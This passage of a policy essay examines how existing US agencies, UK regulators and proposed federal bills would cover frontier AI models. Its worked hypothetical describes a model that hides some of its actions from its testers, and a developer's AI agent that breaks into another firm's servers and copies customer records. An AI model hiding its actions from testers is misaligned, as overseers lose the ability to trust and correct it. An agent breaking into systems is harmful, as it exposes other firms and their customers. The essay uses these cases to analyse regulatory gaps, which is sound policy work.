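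Existing agencies also know the industries in which companies use AI. The FDA has authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A new AI agency would have to hire its own medical reviewers or rely on the FDA.

Sometimes an old law fills the gap until Congress writes a better one. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes one such law in its review of Freeman and Spence's article. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters so that boats could pass, and officials used it for that purpose for about two-thirds of a century. In the 1960s the Supreme Court let the government use it against industrial pollution, and in 1970 President Nixon built a national permit program on it. A judge halted the program a year later, and in 1972 Congress passed the modern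 Clean Water Act, which has its own permit system.

### What can go wrong

An existing law can fit a new problem so badly that it becomes unworkable. The Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which is a lot of soot but very little carbon dioxide. If the EPA had applied those thresholds to greenhouse gases, one permit program would have grown from fewer than 15,000 sources to about 6.1 million. The agency instead raised the threshold to as much as 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not change thresholds set by statute, though it let the agency limit greenhouse gases from large plants that already needed permits for other pollutants.

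Courts have also become less willing to accept new readings of old laws. In 2022 the Supreme Court counted Congress's inaction against the EPA's power-plant rule. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, had argued that judges are more likely to sympathize with a novel reading when Congress has shown that it can't legislate on the subject, which is a poor guide now. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) lists constraints on agencies besides *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. In *Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court restricted agencies' power to impose civil penalties in their own tribunals, and the Trump administration has cut agency staff. The paper describes American administration as "more subordinate than at any point since 1935".

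*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies these doctrines to AI and finds "no doubt" that requiring approval for AI models would raise a major question. Agencies such as the FAA and the FDA can regulate new technology in their own fields, but none has specific authority over the capabilities of AI models.

Guidance based on an old law can also disappear when the administration changes. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders using complex algorithms that they still had to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The law still requires lenders to give those reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how it applies to AI.

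Freeman and Spence thought agencies adapting old laws were "surprisingly accountable" to the president, Congress, the courts and the public. The AI cases support this less, because most never reached a judge, and the Pentagon case did only because Anthropic was willing to sue a customer.

### One model and six agencies

Suppose a company in California trains a frontier model on lawfully obtained data. In the company's own tests, the model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus and hides some of its actions from the testers. The company still offers the model to the public through a website and sells access to other businesses, while keeping the weights private.

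A fraudster then uses the model to call people in a cloned voice. A medical company builds it into software that reads chest scans, and the software misses tumors. A carmaker uses it to help steer cars, and some of them crash. An AI agent that the developer is running breaks into another firm's servers and copies customers' records.

| Agency | Before release | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | No role | Can fine the fraudster for calling without consent |
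| FTC | Can order the developer to answer questions, but not to run tests | Can sue over false safety claims, or over the stolen records |
| Commerce Department | Can test the model if the developer agrees, and can require a license to export it | Can restrict foreign access |
| FDA | Reviews the scan-reading software, but not the model on its own | Can order the medical company to recall the software |
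| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | No approval role | Can order the carmaker to recall the cars |
| Pentagon | Can set terms for the version it buys | Can stop buying, or exclude the developer as a supply-chain risk |

The FDA has the most power before release, but only over products with a medical purpose. Software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the medical company would need permission to sell its scan reader. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a similar case. If a comparable device is already on the market, the company can use the faster 510(k) route and show that its product is substantially equivalent. Otherwise it would probably use the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

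The developer of the underlying model has no such duty unless it makes medical claims, even if millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms.

NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, most of which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The agency acts when it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars over its Autopilot system and sent them a software update. In the example, a recall would fix the cars but leave the model available for every other use. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which is closer to incident reporting than anything federal law requires of AI developers.

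None of the six agencies has a clear duty to act on what the developer found in its own tests. The FTC would need to show a misleading claim or a likely injury to consumers. The Commerce Department could keep the model from foreign users, but its export powers don't reach an American who wants to make a virus. The Pentagon could refuse to buy the model, but that would protect only the Pentagon. If the developer never released the model and used it only for its own research, even fewer of these powers would apply.

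State law comes closer. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law could require the company to report the deception, depending partly on whether the company had designed the tests to provoke it.

The FCC began regulating orbital debris by adding questions to an application that satellite companies already had to file. There is no such application for AI models. Developers need chips, electricity and buildings, and a satellite license if the data center is in orbit, but no agency that controls any of these asks how the finished model will behave.

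### The license that export law nearly created

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration built something close to a licensing system. On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to them.

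Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export under export law. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to withdraw a controlled model from everyone.

On June 26 OpenAI, at the government's request, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". Less than two weeks later the administration approved a general release. In August it reportedly finished the rules for its voluntary review but did not publish them.

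Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department six days after it imposed export controls on frontier AI, asking about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked which agencies and officials would judge a model's risk and decide on its release, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

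The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It objected mainly to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress. Those objections are sound. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and an administration could approve one company's model and delay a rival's without explaining why.

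The administration's task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, has since also asked developers to hire outside safety auditors by a December 31 deadline, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### Britain's experiment with existing regulators

The United Kingdom chose to rely on existing regulators as a deliberate policy. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles for AI:

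- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The UK government asked the regulators of medicine, finance, communications, data protection and other fields to apply its AI principles under existing laws. It gave them no new powers and no legal duty to follow the principles, though in 2024 it promised £10 million to improve their technical skills.

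The approach worked reasonably well where a regulator already had a close relationship with an industry. Under existing law, the medicines regulator set up a program called AI Airlock to test AI medical devices with their manufacturers, and the financial regulator began helping banks test AI services with real customers.

General-purpose models were harder for existing regulators to cover. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children. Ofcom could investigate X under the Online Safety Act, but it said the act did not let it investigate images people created with the separate Grok app. The data protection regulator opened its own investigation. In February the government promised to extend the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

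For the most capable models, Britain created the AI Security Institute, which has tested models from the leading American developers. Its access depends on the companies' cooperation, and it can't block a release. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

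The British government planned for its existing regulators to cover AI and coordinated them, but still had nobody with power over a general-purpose model before release. The similar gap in the American system is therefore not just a result of the FCC's or the FTC's statutes.

### Proposals for a law written for AI

Some proposals give an existing agency a specific new power. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously in 2025, requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces it and can seek fines. The proposed GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require makers of self-driving cars to prepare a documented argument that their vehicles are safe. Such laws avoid most legal doubts about an agency's authority,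 but each deals with one use of AI, so none would have covered the virus or the deception in the example.

In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the developers, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's reason for not relying on promises: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

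Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused carelessly.

In Congress, the most radical proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until the department has set its rules. Companies can currently release models while Congress decides what to do, but under the bill, any delay in setting up the department would prolong the pause.

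The bill's definitions would be difficult to enforce. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale outperform most people at many tasks, so the department would have to decide early whether those models were legal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

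The other main bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them using Hashim and colleagues' descriptions.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
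| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block those that seem too dangerous |

The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, except that developers could read the rules. The SAFE AI Act would go further and also cover models that a company uses only internally. It would let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, such as the break-in in the example. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which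 Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have done so. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican among the three bills' main sponsors, said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

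The Commerce Department is a sensible place for the regulator because it already tests models and controls exports of AI technology. But it mainly exists to promote American business, and its voluntary certificate for space missions shows how little it can do without express powers.

### Replies from the critics

Critics object to these plans for different reasons. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and similar duties, and that the system would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

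A law could limit those costs by covering only the most capable models, as California's does. That would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would leave out smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, and many safety advocates worry about those models too.

Other critics fear that the companies will get rules that are too weak. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought it foolish of Trump to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set the safety standards, and for mandatory independent audits.

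The two versions of the capture charge call for opposite remedies, since stricter standards would address ARI's concern but raise the fixed costs that Sacks objects to. Amodei's outline looks less self-serving than either version suggests, because a company seeking protection would normally ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. Still, the outline may not be strict enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei about states and liability but called even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

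Another objection is that the government may lack the capacity to regulate AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier AI is hard to define, that experts are hard to hire, and that public debt makes ambitious new programs hard to fund. The independent verification organizations in two of the bills partly address this objection, since private evaluators can pay more than the civil service. But if developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have an incentive to be lenient.

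Even an agency that Congress creates for a new technology can start out too weak. Congress founded the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulatory agency, in 1887 to regulate railroads. Five years later Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek its abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not clearly grant that power until 1906.

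The July version of the FRONTIER Act carried a similar risk. It gave a new under secretary of commerce only "narrow" power to write rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). One critique was titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. After *Loper Bright*, a regulator with narrow powers can't count on judges to interpret those powers broadly when AI developers do something the drafters did not foresee.
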